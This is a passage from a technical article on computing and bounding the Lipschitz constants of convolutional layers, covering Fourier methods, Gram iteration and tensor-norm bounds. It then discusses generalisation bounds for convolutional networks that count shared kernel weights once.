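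Signs matter as well once there are two input channels. A layer with two input channels, two output channels and a 1 × 1 kernel has the same 2 × 2 matrix P at every frequency. If all four weights are 1, the constant is 2. Changing one weight to −1 reduces the constant to √2, although each of the four single-channel filters still has constant 1. This is why step 3 assembles a matrix at each frequency instead of taking the largest response of each pair of channels.

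### Why reshaping the kernel is not enough

Before 2018, a common shortcut was to reshape the kernel into a matrix with one row per filter and use its spectral norm σ as the layer's Lipschitz constant. With c channels and a d × d input, the reshaped kernel has at most c singular values, while the unrolled matrix has cd².

For the averaging filter, the reshaped kernel is a single row of length 1/3, while the true constant is 1. This factor of 3 is the largest discrepancy a 3 × 3 kernel allows. The filter (−1, 2, −1) has length √6, about 2.45, and constant 4. Changing the sign of its last weight leaves the length unchanged but lowers the constant for inputs of length 8 to 2.83, because the response is now 2 + 2i sin ω. In a dense layer, reversing the sign of all the weights from one input never changes the spectral norm. A convolution applies the same weight to different pixels at different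 positions, so the weight's sign relative to its neighbours determines which patterns the filter amplifies.

The frequency response also explains why the image size matters so little. The formula for P does not contain d, so the image size only determines the frequencies at which P is evaluated, with a larger image giving a finer grid. Doubling the width keeps all the old frequencies and adds new ones, so the constant cannot fall, and it cannot exceed the peak of the response over all real frequencies.

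An inequality for sums of waves limits how far below the peak the constant can be. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, use it to estimate the constant for a large image from a calculation on a small one. For the exact constant s on a d × d image it implies

peak response ≤ s / (1 − 2⌊k/2⌋/d).

With a 3 × 3 kernel and a 32 × 32 image, the peak is at most 6.7% above s. With a 224 × 224 image, it is at most 0.9% above s. So we can compute the constant once on a fairly small image and know it to within a few per cent for every larger one.

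### Zero padding and the large-image limit

Most networks use zero padding, for which the waves no longer decouple exactly, but the peak response is still an upper bound. Zero-padded convolution is equivalent to placing the image in a larger field of zeros, applying the circular convolution there, and discarding the outputs outside the original frame. Adding zeros preserves length, and discarding outputs cannot increase it. The zero-padded constant is therefore at most the circular constant on the larger field, which is at most the peak. Yi (2020) proves the same bound with a Fourier integral in *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers*.

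The constant for the same image can be larger with zero padding than with circular padding. An alternating pattern does not fit round a circle of length 7, so on an input of that length the filter (−1, 2, −1) has constant 3.80 with circular padding and 3.85 with zero padding. A guaranteed upper bound for zero padding therefore needs a correction factor, such as the one in the inequality above. Delattre and colleagues prove such a bound.

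Yi's main theorem is that, as the image grows, the share of a one-channel convolution's singular values in any given range approaches the share of frequencies at which the size of the response is in that range. For several channels, the singular values of P replace the size of the response. The type of padding does not affect this limit, because it changes only pixels near the border, and their share of the image shrinks to zero. Yi also shows that the average difference between the zero-padded singular values and their circular counterparts shrinks at least as fast as 1/d.

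An average error can be small even when the error in the largest singular value is large, and Yi warns that the theorem allows the largest circular singular value to grow with the image. It cannot grow without limit, because the circular and zero-padded constants never exceed the peak response, which they approach as the image grows. For the filter (−1, 2, −1), the zero-padded constant is 3.88 at length 8, 3.991 at length 32 and 3.9998 at length 224.

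The approximation is worst for large kernels on small images. Yi generated random kernels with eight input and eight output channels and compared the circular values with the exact zero-padded ones, averaging over 100 trials.

| Kernel | Error in the largest value, 10 × 10 image | Error in the largest value, 20 × 20 image | Total error over all values, 10 × 10 image | Total error over all values, 20 × 20 image |
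|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 16.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% | 9.1% |
| 7 × 7 | 31.4% | 8.4% | 30.9% | 14.0% |
| 9 × 9 | 51.9% | 13.7% | 46.4% | 18.4% |

Doubling the image width roughly halves the total error, as the theorem suggests, but it cuts the error in the largest value to about a quarter. The filter (−1, 2, −1) behaves similarly, since its gap of 2 − 2cos(π/(d + 1)) shrinks like 1/d². For 3 × 3 kernels, the error in the largest value was 5.6% even on a 10 × 10 image, and Yi found little difference between the two largest values in trained networks with 3 × 3 kernels. Circular padding is therefore a good approximation for most layers of a modern image classifier, but a poor one for a wide kernel late in a network, where pooling has shrunk the image to a few pixels across.

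### Stride

A layer with stride t computes only every t-th output in each direction. Dropping outputs cannot increase the constant, so the value for stride 1 is an upper bound. To get the exact value, we split the input into t² smaller images, each made of every t-th pixel in each direction, starting from a different offset. Each kernel weight multiplies pixels from only one of these images. The layer is therefore a sum of stride-1 convolutions on the smaller images, as *LEAN* (2020) explains for stride 2, and we can treat the t² images as extra input channels.

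Senderovich and colleagues prove the general formula for circular padding when the stride t divides d. It uses (d/t)² matrices of size c × t²c instead of d² matrices of size c × c. The matrices are wider because waves that differ on the full grid can be identical at every t-th pixel, so each output frequency combines t² input frequencies. With a single channel, the strided response is the root mean square of the t² ordinary responses.

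For the averaging filter on a 32 × 32 image, the constant is 1 at stride 1, 5/9 at stride 2 and 1/3 at stride 4. At stride 4 the patches no longer overlap, so no pixel counts more than once and the constant equals the spectral norm of the reshaped kernel. The pre-2018 shortcut is therefore exact whenever the stride is at least the kernel width. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) also reports a smaller constant at the larger stride for random 3 × 3 kernels with 64 input and 64 output channels, 38.1 at stride 2 and 31.9 at stride 4.

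### Clipping singular values during training

Once all the singular values are known, Sedghi and colleagues limit them by replacing each one above a chosen ceiling with the ceiling itself, reassembling the matrices P, and applying the inverse Fourier transform. The result is still a convolution, and it is the nearest matrix to the original in Frobenius norm among all those whose spectral norm is at most the ceiling. But its kernel can be as large as the image, so they discard every weight outside the original k × k window, which can push the Lipschitz constant above the ceiling again.

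For example, clipping the filter (−1, 2, −1) on length 8 to a ceiling of 2 produces a filter with six non-zero weights. Cropping it to three leaves approximately (−0.5, 1.4, −0.5), whose constant is 2.40. A second round of clipping and cropping lowers the constant to 2.19. Alternating the two steps indefinitely would converge to a small kernel within the ceiling, but Sedghi and colleagues found that one round often came close enough, especially since training changes the weights slowly and each round builds on the last.

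They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a 32-layer residual network of 2.4 million parameters. The baseline used a learning-rate schedule tuned by grid search and reached a test error of 6.2% after 250 epochs, or passes through the training data. Its convolutional layers had constants between 2.5 and 2.8. In the clipped runs, they applied one round of clipping every 100 training steps, with ceilings between 0.1 and 3.0.

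| Ceiling on the singular values | Test error |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2% |
| 1.0 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | 6.7% |

Ceilings of 2.5 and 3.0 made little difference, as expected from the baseline's constants. The best setting corrected about 90 of the 10,000 test images. This is a useful gain for a network that was already tuned, but it was measured on only one architecture and one data set. The tightest ceiling did worse than no clipping, so a smaller constant was not always better.

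The network also used batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard spread and then multiplies it by a trainable factor. That factor can undo the clipping, so the experiment did not control the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. This probably also explains why a ceiling as low as 0.1 did so little damage. Sedghi and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment without batch normalisation. They trained 150 networks for 100 epochs each, covering every combination of five clipping settings (including no clipping), five learning rates, two batch sizes and three decay schedules. Clipping improved the best result and made the test error less sensitive to the other choices. Clipping also helped in a similar experiment with batch normalisation. These results are evidence that limiting the constants is useful regularisation, but none of these experiments included a generalisation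 bound.

Clipping the singular values of the reshaped kernel instead, with a ceiling of 0.2, gave the same best accuracy, so the gain did not depend on having the exact constant. When both methods ran at every step, the exact method was faster, taking 11,004 seconds for 10,000 batches against 14,490 for the reshaped kernel, probably because a graphics processor can handle its many small matrices in parallel.

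Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues later found that clipping is limited because a small kernel cannot produce an arbitrary set of singular values. For example, a 1 × 1 kernel on one channel multiplies every frequency by the same number, so its singular values are all equal and none can be lowered without lowering the rest. The 2018 procedure is also inexact for other kinds of padding and for strides above 1. Their alternative repeatedly finds the largest singular value of the actual layer and adjusts the kernel's weights to reduce it. They compared clipping methods on a small network with four combinations of kernel size, padding and stride, and only theirs reached the target of 1 in all four.

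## Faster upper bounds on the constant, 2018 to 2026

The exact method is practical when layers are clipped only every hundred steps, but many training methods add the layers' constants to the loss as a penalty, so they need each constant and its gradient at every step. *Fantastic Four* timed the Fourier method on a ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, trained on the ImageNet photographs. Each 3 × 3 layer took between 3 and 16 seconds on a graphics processor, even when computing only the largest singular value at each frequency.

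The gradient of the largest singular value with respect to the unrolled matrix is the outer product of two singular vectors. It generally has non-zero values at entries where the matrix is always zero, and different values for copies of the same weight. To get the gradient for the kernel, we have to discard the values at the zero entries and add up the values for the copies of each weight.

A faster estimate of the Lipschitz constant is safe to use in a generalisation bound only if it is at least as large as the true constant, because an underestimate can make the bound false. An overestimate only makes the bound looser.

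### Power iteration

Power iteration estimates the largest singular value of a matrix M without decomposing it. It starts from a random vector of length 1, multiplies it by M and then by the transpose of M, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round amplifies the direction that M stretches most more than the others, so the vector gradually turns towards it. The estimate is the length of Mu, where u is the current vector. For a convolution, multiplying by M means applying the layer without its bias, so there is no need to build the unrolled matrix.

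For the filter (−1, 2, −1) on a circular input of length 8, power iteration starting from a single bright pixel gives estimates of √6 (about 2.45), 3.63, 3.79 and 3.87. The true constant is 4. Each estimate is the length of the filter's output for a vector of length 1, so it cannot exceed the constant, which is the largest such length. The estimates converge slowly when the second singular value is close to the first.

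Weights change little between training steps, so a common shortcut is to run one round per step, starting from the previous step's vector. The resulting estimate is good enough for a penalty but is not a guaranteed upper bound. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* uses five rounds, which need less computation than the Fourier method, and divides the kernel by the estimate to bring the layer's constant down to 1. If such an estimate were 3% too low, the layer's constant would still be about 1.03, and the constants of twenty such layers would multiply to about 1.8.

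### Four reshapings of the kernel

The limit kσ, based on the kernel reshaped with one row per filter, is already a guaranteed upper bound. *Fantastic Four* adds three other reshapings and takes the smallest result. With c input and c output channels, the four matrices hold the same k²c² weights:

- T has size c × k²c, with all kernel positions along the columns.
- U has size k²c × c, with all kernel positions along the rows.
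- R has size kc × kc, with vertical positions along the rows and horizontal ones along the columns.
- S has size kc × kc, with the two directions exchanged.

The bound on the layer's constant s is

s ≤ k · min(‖T‖, ‖U‖, ‖R‖, ‖S‖), where ‖·‖ is the spectral norm.

The factor k comes from the complex exponentials in the frequency response. The response at any frequency equals R multiplied on the left by a row of k identity matrices, each scaled by a complex number of modulus 1, and on the right by a similar column. These outer matrices each have spectral norm √k, so the response has norm at most √k · ‖R‖ · √k = k‖R‖. For T and U, all k² identity matrices are on the same side, and together they have norm k. Yi showed that this kind of bound limits the peak response over all frequencies, so it also covers zero padding.

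In one dimension the factor is √k. For the filter (−1, 2, −1), every reshaping is a single row or column with Euclidean norm √6, so the bound is √3 · √6, or about 4.24, and the true constant is 4. For the 3 × 3 averaging filter, the bound is 3 · 1/3 = 1, which equals the true constant. The worst case is a 3 × 3 filter with a single non-zero weight of 1. It only shifts the image, so its constant is 1, but the bound is 3.

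On the trained ResNet18, the bound was between 1.02 and 1.55 times the true constant for the 3 × 3 layers, and computing it took about 0.03 seconds per layer. The choice of reshaping matters most for the 7 × 7 first layer, where the four candidates range from 28.9 to 77.3 and the true value at stride 1 is 15.9.

Yi also gives a simpler bound, the sum of the spectral norms of the k² matrices K[p, q], one for each kernel position. For the kernel (−1, 2, −1) this is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which equals the constant. On five 3 × 3 layers of ResNet18, the sum exceeded the constant by 26% to 120%, while the better of R and S exceeded it by 10% to 63%. Computing the sum took less than a tenth of the time.

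### Gram iteration

All of these bounds have an error that more computation cannot remove. Gram iteration, which *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* introduced, starts above the true value and converges to it. Each step replaces a matrix G with G\*G, where G\* is the conjugate transpose, and this squares every singular value. After N steps, we take the Frobenius norm and undo the squaring with a root:

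bound after N steps = (σ₁^m + σ₂^m + …)^(1/m), with m = 2^(N+1).

The sum includes σ₁^m, so the bound is never below σ₁, and the other terms soon become negligible. For a matrix with singular values 2 and 1, the bound is 2.236 before the first step, 2.031 after one step and 2.001 after two. Convergence is slowest when all singular values are equal. Even then, for a 64 × 64 matrix, the bound is at most 6.7% too high after five steps and 0.2% after ten.

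The 2023 paper tested Gram iteration on 100 random matrices of size 2,000 × 1,000. Ten steps overestimated the norm by 0.0007% on average and took 1.8 milliseconds. A hundred steps of power iteration underestimated it by 0.14% and took 10.3 milliseconds.

For a convolution with circular padding, we apply Gram iteration to the matrix P at each frequency and take the largest result. This replaces the singular value decompositions with matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very fast. The method still stores a matrix for every frequency, so memory use grows with image size.

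Rounding errors can invalidate a guarantee that holds in exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tracks the rounding error of Gram iteration and proves that the computed value never falls below the true norm. This method runs orders of magnitude faster than exact rational arithmetic, but Murray's certifier handles only dense networks.

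Delattre and colleagues extended Gram iteration to zero padding in 2024. One way is to keep the Fourier calculation and multiply its result by a correction factor. With the frequencies on a g × g grid, the factor is

(1 − α)^(−1/m), where α = m⌊k/2⌋/g must be below 1.

Each Gram step doubles how fast the response can oscillate, so more steps require a finer grid to avoid missing a peak between grid points. For a 3 × 3 kernel and a 224 × 224 grid, the correction for five steps is 0.5%. A 32 × 32 grid allows only three steps, with a correction of 4.4%. The grid does not have to match the image size, so we can use a finer grid for a small image if there is enough memory.

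The other method, which doesn't use frequencies, convolves the kernel with a mirrored copy of itself, adds up the absolute values of the resulting weights, and takes the square root. (With several channels, it uses the largest such sum for any one channel.) For example, the kernel (−1, 2, 1) has a peak response of √8, or about 2.83, and its absolute weights add up to 4. One step produces (−1, 0, 6, 0, −1), whose absolute weights add up to 8, so the bound drops from 4 to √8, which is exact. However, the kernel nearly doubles in width at each step, growing from 3 to 129 after six steps.

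### The tensor norm

*Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* returns to bounds that use only the kernel, and improves on the four reshapings. It treats the kernel as an array with four axes (output channel, input channel, vertical position and horizontal position) and defines

‖K‖_σ = max |Σ K[p, q]_{ab} x_a y_b u_p v_q|,

where the maximum is over complex vectors x, y, u and v of length 1. For stride 1, the layer's constant then satisfies

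‖K‖_σ ≤ s ≤ k‖K‖_σ.

The upper bound holds because the frequency response is the same sum with two waves in place of u and v. Each wave has length √k, so rescaling both to length 1 gives a factor of k, and the maximum over all unit vectors is at least as large as the maximum over the rescaled waves. By the lower bound, k‖K‖_σ is at most k times the true value, or √(hw) times for a kernel of height h and width w.

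The tensor bound never exceeds the reshaping bound. A reshaped matrix merges some of the axes, so its spectral norm is a maximum over more vectors, including ones that do not split into a separate vector for each axis. A one-dimensional filter with a single channel has no axes to merge, so both bounds give 4.24 for (−1, 2, −1).

The algorithm for computing ‖K‖_σ fixes three of the four vectors, chooses the best fourth, and repeats this for each vector in turn. One pass takes about as many operations as the kernel has weights, whatever the size of the image. The passes approach the maximum from below and can get stuck at a local maximum, so the 2024 paper recommends several restarts when there is no good starting point. The theorem guarantees an upper bound, but the algorithm may return a number slightly below it.

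The reshaping bounds can also fall below the true constant when their norms are computed by power iteration. For one 1 × 1 layer of ResNet18, the computed bound was 2.03, but the true constant was 2.05. With larger kernels, the factor k usually makes the bound loose enough to stay above the true constant despite such errors.

On random kernels between 3 × 3 and 7 × 7, the tensor bound was 1% to 13% too high, and the reshaping bound was 65% to 165% too high. The tensor bound was less accurate on trained kernels: it was 1% to 43% too high for the 3 × 3 layers of ResNet18 and 82% too high for the first layer. These figures take the stride into account, which reduces the first layer's true constant from 15.9 to 8.2.

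### Accuracy and speed on trained networks

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* compares most of these methods on the same ResNet18. The reference values come from 100 rounds of power iteration with zero padding, and the layer values ignore the stride. The Toeplitz formula is an older closed-form bound. The last two columns combine the layer values into a bound for the whole network.

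| Method | First layer, 7 × 7 | First 3 × 3 layer | A late 3 × 3 layer, 512 channels | Network bound relative to reference | Time for the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration (reference) | 15.91 | 6.00 | 17.5 | 1 | 0.71 s |
| Exact Fourier method | 15.91 | 6.00 | 17.60 | 1.47 | 185 s |
| Gram iteration | 15.91 | 6.00 | 17.60 | 1.47 | 0.039 s |
| Four reshapings | 28.89 | 9.32 | 18.37 | 88 | 0.50 s |
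| Toeplitz formula | 22.25 | 17.59 | 59.04 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 0.039 s |

Gram iteration matches the exact method and is nearly 5,000 times faster. Both exceed the reference by 47%, probably mostly because they assume circular padding.

The ranking changes when the methods are used during training. In the same 2023 paper, training a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 took 11.4 seconds per epoch without a penalty, 31.9 with Gram iteration, 38.4 with the reshaping bound and about 6,750 with the exact method. In the 2024 tensor-norm paper, training a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, took 141.0 seconds per epoch without a penalty, 143.6 with the tensor bound and 143.7 with the reshaping bound, while Gram iteration ran out of memory.

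The two papers differ on how much computation the reshaping bound takes, probably because the first ran ten rounds of power iteration at every step and the second ran one and reused the vectors. Gram iteration has to start afresh each time. A tighter bound made little difference to test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the penalty raised it from 73.84% to 74.91% with the reshaping bound and to 74.99% with the tensor bound.

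Newer work has mostly made exact values faster to compute. With 16 channels, the method of van Betteray and colleagues was slower than the fast Fourier transform on images up to 8 pixels wide, but 1.09 times as fast at 256 pixels and 1.44 times as fast at 16,384. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) trains the frequency responses directly, which gives the exact constant with almost no extra computation but requires designing the network around such layers.

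Gram iteration with the padding correction offers the best mix of accuracy, speed and guarantee among these methods for measuring an ordinary trained network. The tensor bound is better for training on large images, where memory is the constraint.

### From layers to the whole network

Even when every layer constant is exact, their product can be too large, both because layers stretch different directions and because some neurons are never active together. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) of a single number x has two linear layers, each with constant √2, so the product is 2. The function's actual constant is 1, because it always returns x. The product is larger because it allows for both neurons being active at once, which never happens.

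A ReLU network is linear on each region of inputs where the same neurons are active. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among these linear maps. A network with 64 neurons has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible on-off patterns, and it is hard to tell which occur. Virmaux and Scaman showed in 2018 that computing the constant is NP-hard, according to *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, so no algorithm can be fast for every network unless P = NP. Most published network bounds leave out batch normalisation, which can increase the constant, so they may not be upper bounds for the network in use.

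Small overestimates for individual layers multiply across the network. The reshaping bound was 88 times too high for ResNet18, about what results from multiplying 20 layer bounds that are each 25% too high. For the 152-layer version, it was about 84,000 times too high on average, compared with 1.92 times for Gram iteration.

In the 2017 generalisation bound, overestimating the constant of every layer by a factor a multiplies the bound by a^(L−1) rather than a^L, because each layer's term leaves out that layer's own constant. With 20 layers, an excess of 5% per layer makes the bound 2.5 times larger, and an excess of 25% makes it 69 times larger. Offsetting the 25% excess would take about 4,800 times as many training images. Exact constants remove this excess but still leave a gap between the product of the layers' constants and the network's own constant. Some later proofs reduce this gap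 by loss augmentation, which replaces the product with quantities measured on the training data.

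## Bounds that count shared weights once, 2019

The largest source of looseness in the 2017 bound is its (2,1) norms, which count each filter once for every position in the image. Better estimates of the Lipschitz constants do not fix this. In May 2019, Long and Sedghi removed the repeated counting by covering the kernel weights instead of the entries of the unrolled matrix. Their paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020.

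Partial solutions already existed. In 2018 Li and colleagues proved a bound that accounts for weight sharing but requires orthonormal filters, an assumption that *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks* (2023) calls unrealistic. In the same year Du and colleagues showed that, for a network with a single convolutional filter, the number of examples needed grows with the size of the filter, not the size of the image. Ledent and colleagues posted a different solution, based on norms, on the same day as Long and Sedghi. Ledent and colleagues also point to a slightly earlier bound by Lee and Raginsky that resembles Long and Sedghi's but applies to unsupervised data compression.

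### Covering the weights

In the simplest version of the theorem, every input has length at most 1, and every activation function has Lipschitz constant 1 and maps zero to zero. The network has L convolutional layers with W kernel weights in total, and a fixed last layer turns the final activations into a single score. The loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most λ times the change in the score. For the ramp loss, λ is 1/γ.

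The proof uses a Lipschitz-parameterised class. The class has a function for each point in the unit ball of a W-dimensional space, measured in any norm. It is Lipschitz-parameterised with constant B if moving a point by a distance r changes the value of its function by at most Br at every input. Points within ε/B of each other then correspond to functions within ε of each other, so a cover of the ball gives a cover of the class.

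It remains to count how many points cover the ball at radius r = ε/B, where r is at most 1.

1. Choose points in the ball that are all more than r apart, and keep adding points until no more fit. Every point of the ball is now within r of a chosen one, since otherwise we could add it.
2. Put a small ball of radius r/2 around each chosen point. These small balls do not overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + r/2.
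3. Volume in W dimensions grows with the W-th power of the radius, so the number of points is at most ((1 + r/2)/(r/2))^W = (1 + 2/r)^W.
4. Since r is at most 1, this is at most (3/r)^W = (3B/ε)^W.

The logarithm of the covering number is therefore at most W log(3B/ε). With B = 10 and ε = 0.1, each weight contributes log 300, or about 5.7. If B were a thousand times larger, each weight would contribute about 12.6.

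### From a change in weights to a change in output

To apply this to a network, we need to know how much its output can change when its kernels change. Suppose two networks have the same weights except in layer j, where one has kernel K_j and the other K′_j. An input x reaches layer j in the same form u in both networks, and its length is then at most s₁⋯s_{j−1}, because x has length at most 1. The two versions of layer j produce outputs that differ by (M_{K_j} − M_{K′_j})u, whose length is at most ‖M_{K_j} − M_{K′_j}‖ times the length of u. The later layers can multiply this difference by at most s_{j+1}⋯s_L. Together,

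|f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ (product of s_i over all layers except j) · ‖M_{K_j} − M_{K′_j}‖.

In a ten-layer network whose layers all have Lipschitz constant 1.1, changing one kernel by a spectral norm of 0.01 changes the score by at most 1.1⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.024.

The next step is to limit the constants s_i. Long and Sedghi assume that every layer has constant 1 at initialisation. Let β_i be the spectral norm of the difference between the trained and initial unrolled matrices of layer i, and let β be an upper limit on the sum of the β_i. By the triangle inequality, s_i is at most 1 + β_i. The product of these terms is largest when the layers share β equally, so

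s₁⋯s_L ≤ (1 + β/L)^L ≤ e^β.

Two networks usually differ in every layer. We can move from one to the other along a straight line in many small steps, changing one layer at a time within each step. Every network on the line is within β of the initialisation, and the networks between two steps exceed this distance only by an amount that shrinks with the step size. Replacing each layer in a single step could lead through a network up to 2β away. Adding up the changes over all the small steps shows that the score changes by at most e^β times the sum of the spectral norms of the layer changes.

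This sum is a norm on the W kernel weights. In this norm, the networks under consideration form a ball of radius β around the initial weights. Shrinking it to a unit ball multiplies the Lipschitz constant by β, and applying the loss multiplies it by λ. The class of losses is therefore Lipschitz-parameterised with constant

B = βλe^β.

### The bound

The logarithm of B is β + log λ + log β, and log β is always smaller than β. Inserting the cover into standard results on uniform convergence gives Long and Sedghi's theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network within distance β of its initialisation satisfies

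test loss ≤ training loss + C √( (W(β + log λ) + log(1/δ))/n ),

where C is a constant that does not depend on the network or the data. Graf and colleagues state the conditions for this form as a large enough n and λβ(1 + β/L)^L of at least 5. A more general version allows initial layers with constants up to 1 + ν, which adds νL to β, and inputs of length up to χ, which adds log χ.

The proof still uses the product of Lipschitz constants, but only its logarithm appears in the bound. In the 2017 proof, the logarithm of the covering number grows with the square of the product, because halving the error in Maurey's lemma takes four times as many draws. With a grid on the weights, halving the error only requires halving the grid spacing, which adds log 2 per weight to the logarithm of the covering number. If the constants of ten layers all double while the distances from initialisation stay the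 same, the 2017 bound becomes 512 times larger, whereas the logarithm of the new covering number increases by 10 log 2, or about 6.9, per weight.

Image size does not appear explicitly in the bound because W counts each kernel weight once, however often the layers apply it, and β consists of spectral norms, which hardly depend on image size. A larger image with the same range of pixel values has a greater Euclidean length, but this affects only log χ. Making an image ten times as wide and ten times as tall adds about 2.3 to the factor that multiplies W.

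### The identity example

Long and Sedghi compare their result with the 2017 bound on the example from the section on dense networks, in which training adds 1/k² to every entry of kernels that start as the identity. The change in each layer has spectral norm c, so the layer's Lipschitz constant rises from 1 to 1 + c, and the total distance β is cL. The number of weights is W = Lk²c². Without the constant C and the term for δ, the new bound is at most

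( c^(3/2) k L + c k √(L log λ) ) / √n.

(Long and Sedghi print the second term without the factor √L.) The (2,1) norm of each layer's change is c^(3/2)d²/k, so the 2017 bound, again without constants and logarithms, is

λ (1 + c)^(L−1) L^(3/2) c^(3/2) d² / (k√n).

A network with ten layers of 64 channels and 3 × 3 kernels, trained on 50,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels, has 368,640 weights. In this example, β is 640 and each layer has a constant of 65. With a margin of 1, so that λ = 1, the new bound is about 69 and the 2017 bound is about 5 × 10²⁰.

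Most of this difference comes from the choice of margin. The product of the layers' constants is 65¹⁰, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁸. No input of length 1 can produce a score larger than this product, so it is also the largest possible margin. At that margin the 2017 bound falls to about 380.

The example also shows that replacing (1 + β/L)^L by e^β loosens the bound when the layers change a lot. The logarithm is 41.7 for the first expression and 640 for the second. The last row of the table uses the first expression, which gives the bound √(W log B/n) with B = λβ(1 + β/L)^L.

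| Bound, without constants and logarithmic factors | Margin 1 | Largest possible margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 bound on the unrolled matrices | 5 × 10²⁰ | 380 |
| Long and Sedghi, as stated | 69 | 66 |
| Long and Sedghi, with (1 + β/L)^L kept | 19 | 7 |

At the largest possible margin, the new bound as stated is smaller than the 2017 bound by a factor of about 6, or about 50 if (1 + β/L)^L is kept. None of the values is below 1, and the number of weights is enough to explain this, since √(W/n) alone is 2.7.

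The exponential has little effect on the bound when the changes are small. If each layer's change has spectral norm 0.1 instead of 64, β is 1 and the product of the constants is at most 2.6. At a margin of 0.1, the new bound is about 5 and the 2017 bound is about 910. The difference comes almost entirely from the 1,024 copies of each filter.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Long and Sedghi also checked whether the quantities in their bound follow the generalisation gap in practice. They trained ten-layer all-convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing numbers of channels. At each width they varied the initial learning rate and batch size, and averaged over five random initialisations.

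The gap between training and test error grew with the product Wβ, as the bound suggests. But it stayed almost flat as W grew, although a bound based only on the number of weights would have risen. Long and Sedghi attribute this to wider networks staying closer to their initial weights, so that β fell as W rose.

Doubling the number of channels in every layer makes W about four times larger, so this explanation requires β to fall to about a quarter of its value to keep Wβ constant. The experiment found that β falls, but did not establish that it falls enough to offset the growth in W. It also compared only trends, since nobody can compute the bound's value without knowing C.

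### Covering one layer at a time

Lin and Zhang (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Convolutional Neural Networks*, also count each kernel weight once, but they cover the layers separately and then combine the covers as in the 2017 proof. They posted the paper several months after Long and Sedghi's, but it is based on a thesis Lin submitted in December 2018.

Consider a layer with W_i kernel weights, each of whose filters works at m positions, and let a_i be the largest Frobenius norm allowed for the kernel. If we change the kernel by a Euclidean distance r, the layer's outputs on the training set change by at most √m · r · ‖Z‖, where ‖Z‖ is the Euclidean length of all the inputs to the layer. The volume argument then gives

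log N(layer, ε) ≤ W_i log(1 + 2a_i √m ‖Z‖/ε).

For a dense layer, the corresponding bound multiplies the logarithm by the number of entries in the weight matrix. A 3 × 3 convolution from 64 channels to 64 channels has 36,864 weights, while the matching dense layer on 32 × 32 images has about 4.3 billion. Lin and Zhang's single-layer bound is therefore more than 100,000 times smaller for the convolution.

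Image size still enters the logarithm through m, but the factor √m is larger than necessary. Each pixel lies in at most k² patches, so k can replace √m. This reduces the factor from 32 to 3 in this layer.

Combining the layers brings in the product of Lipschitz constants, which at first is still inside a logarithm. Lin and Zhang then simplify the sum over layers with the inequality log(1 + x) ≤ √x, and this brings the product back out. Dudley's integral takes another square root, so the final bound contains the fourth root of the product. For L identical layers with constant s, inputs of length at most 1 and margin γ, it is of order

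s^((L−1)/4) · L^(3/4) · √W_i · a^(1/4) · m^(1/8) / (γ^(1/4) √n).

For ten layers with constant 2, the fourth root of the product is 5.7, while the square root of its logarithm is 2.6. The gap is much wider for larger constants. In the identity example, Lin and Zhang's bound is about 300,000 at margin 1 and about 9 at the largest possible margin, again without constant factors. Keeping the logarithm reduces these values to about 19 and 6, almost the same as those from Long and Sedghi's argument with (1 + β/L)^L. The two methods of covering the weights are therefore about equally good here, and most of the difference between the published bounds comes from the inequalities used to simplify them.

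Lin and Zhang emphasise that their bound grows like L^(3/4), compared with L^(3/2) for the 2017 bound. This holds only if the product of the constants stays the same as layers are added. Otherwise the factor s^((L−1)/4) soon outgrows any power of L.

Later work kept the logarithm. *Non-asymptotic Excess Risk Bounds for Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Shen, Jiao and colleagues, 2021) extends the covering argument to layers with biases, which none of the bounds above cover. It allows a separate bias at every position, so a filter with r weights counts as r + m parameters. For the 64-channel layer, this raises the count from 36,864 to 102,400 and makes it grow with the image size. Most convolutional layers have one bias per output channel, which would add only 64 parameters. The 2022 parameter-driven bound of Graf and colleagues removes m from the logarithm.

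### Standard, depthwise and pointwise convolutions

Lin and Zhang's bound depends on the spectral norm of each unrolled matrix. For three kinds of convolution, they derive upper limits on this norm from the kernel alone.

- A standard convolution has a constant of at most √m times the Frobenius norm of its kernel. This is simply the Frobenius norm of the unrolled matrix.
- A depthwise convolution applies one filter to each channel and does not mix channels, so its constant is the largest constant of any one filter. If the patches do not overlap, this is the largest Euclidean length of any filter. If they overlap, it is at most the largest sum of absolute weights in any filter.
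- A pointwise convolution has a 1 × 1 kernel and only mixes channels. Its constant is exactly the spectral norm of the kernel, written as a matrix with one row per filter.

The limit for standard convolutions is very loose, as Lin and Zhang acknowledge. It is 256 for the layer with 64 orthogonal filters of length 1 from the section on dense networks, while the layer's true Lipschitz constant is at most 3. The limit for overlapping depthwise filters is often much tighter, and for the filter (−1, 2, −1) it is exact on circular inputs of even length.

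Depthwise and pointwise convolutions are the main components of MobileNets, a family of networks designed for phones. A 3 × 3 depthwise layer followed by a pointwise layer, with 64 channels throughout, has 4,672 weights. A standard 3 × 3 layer has 36,864, about eight times as many. If the depthwise and pointwise layers replace the standard layer and nothing else changes, a bound that grows with the square root of the number of weights shrinks by a factor of nearly three.

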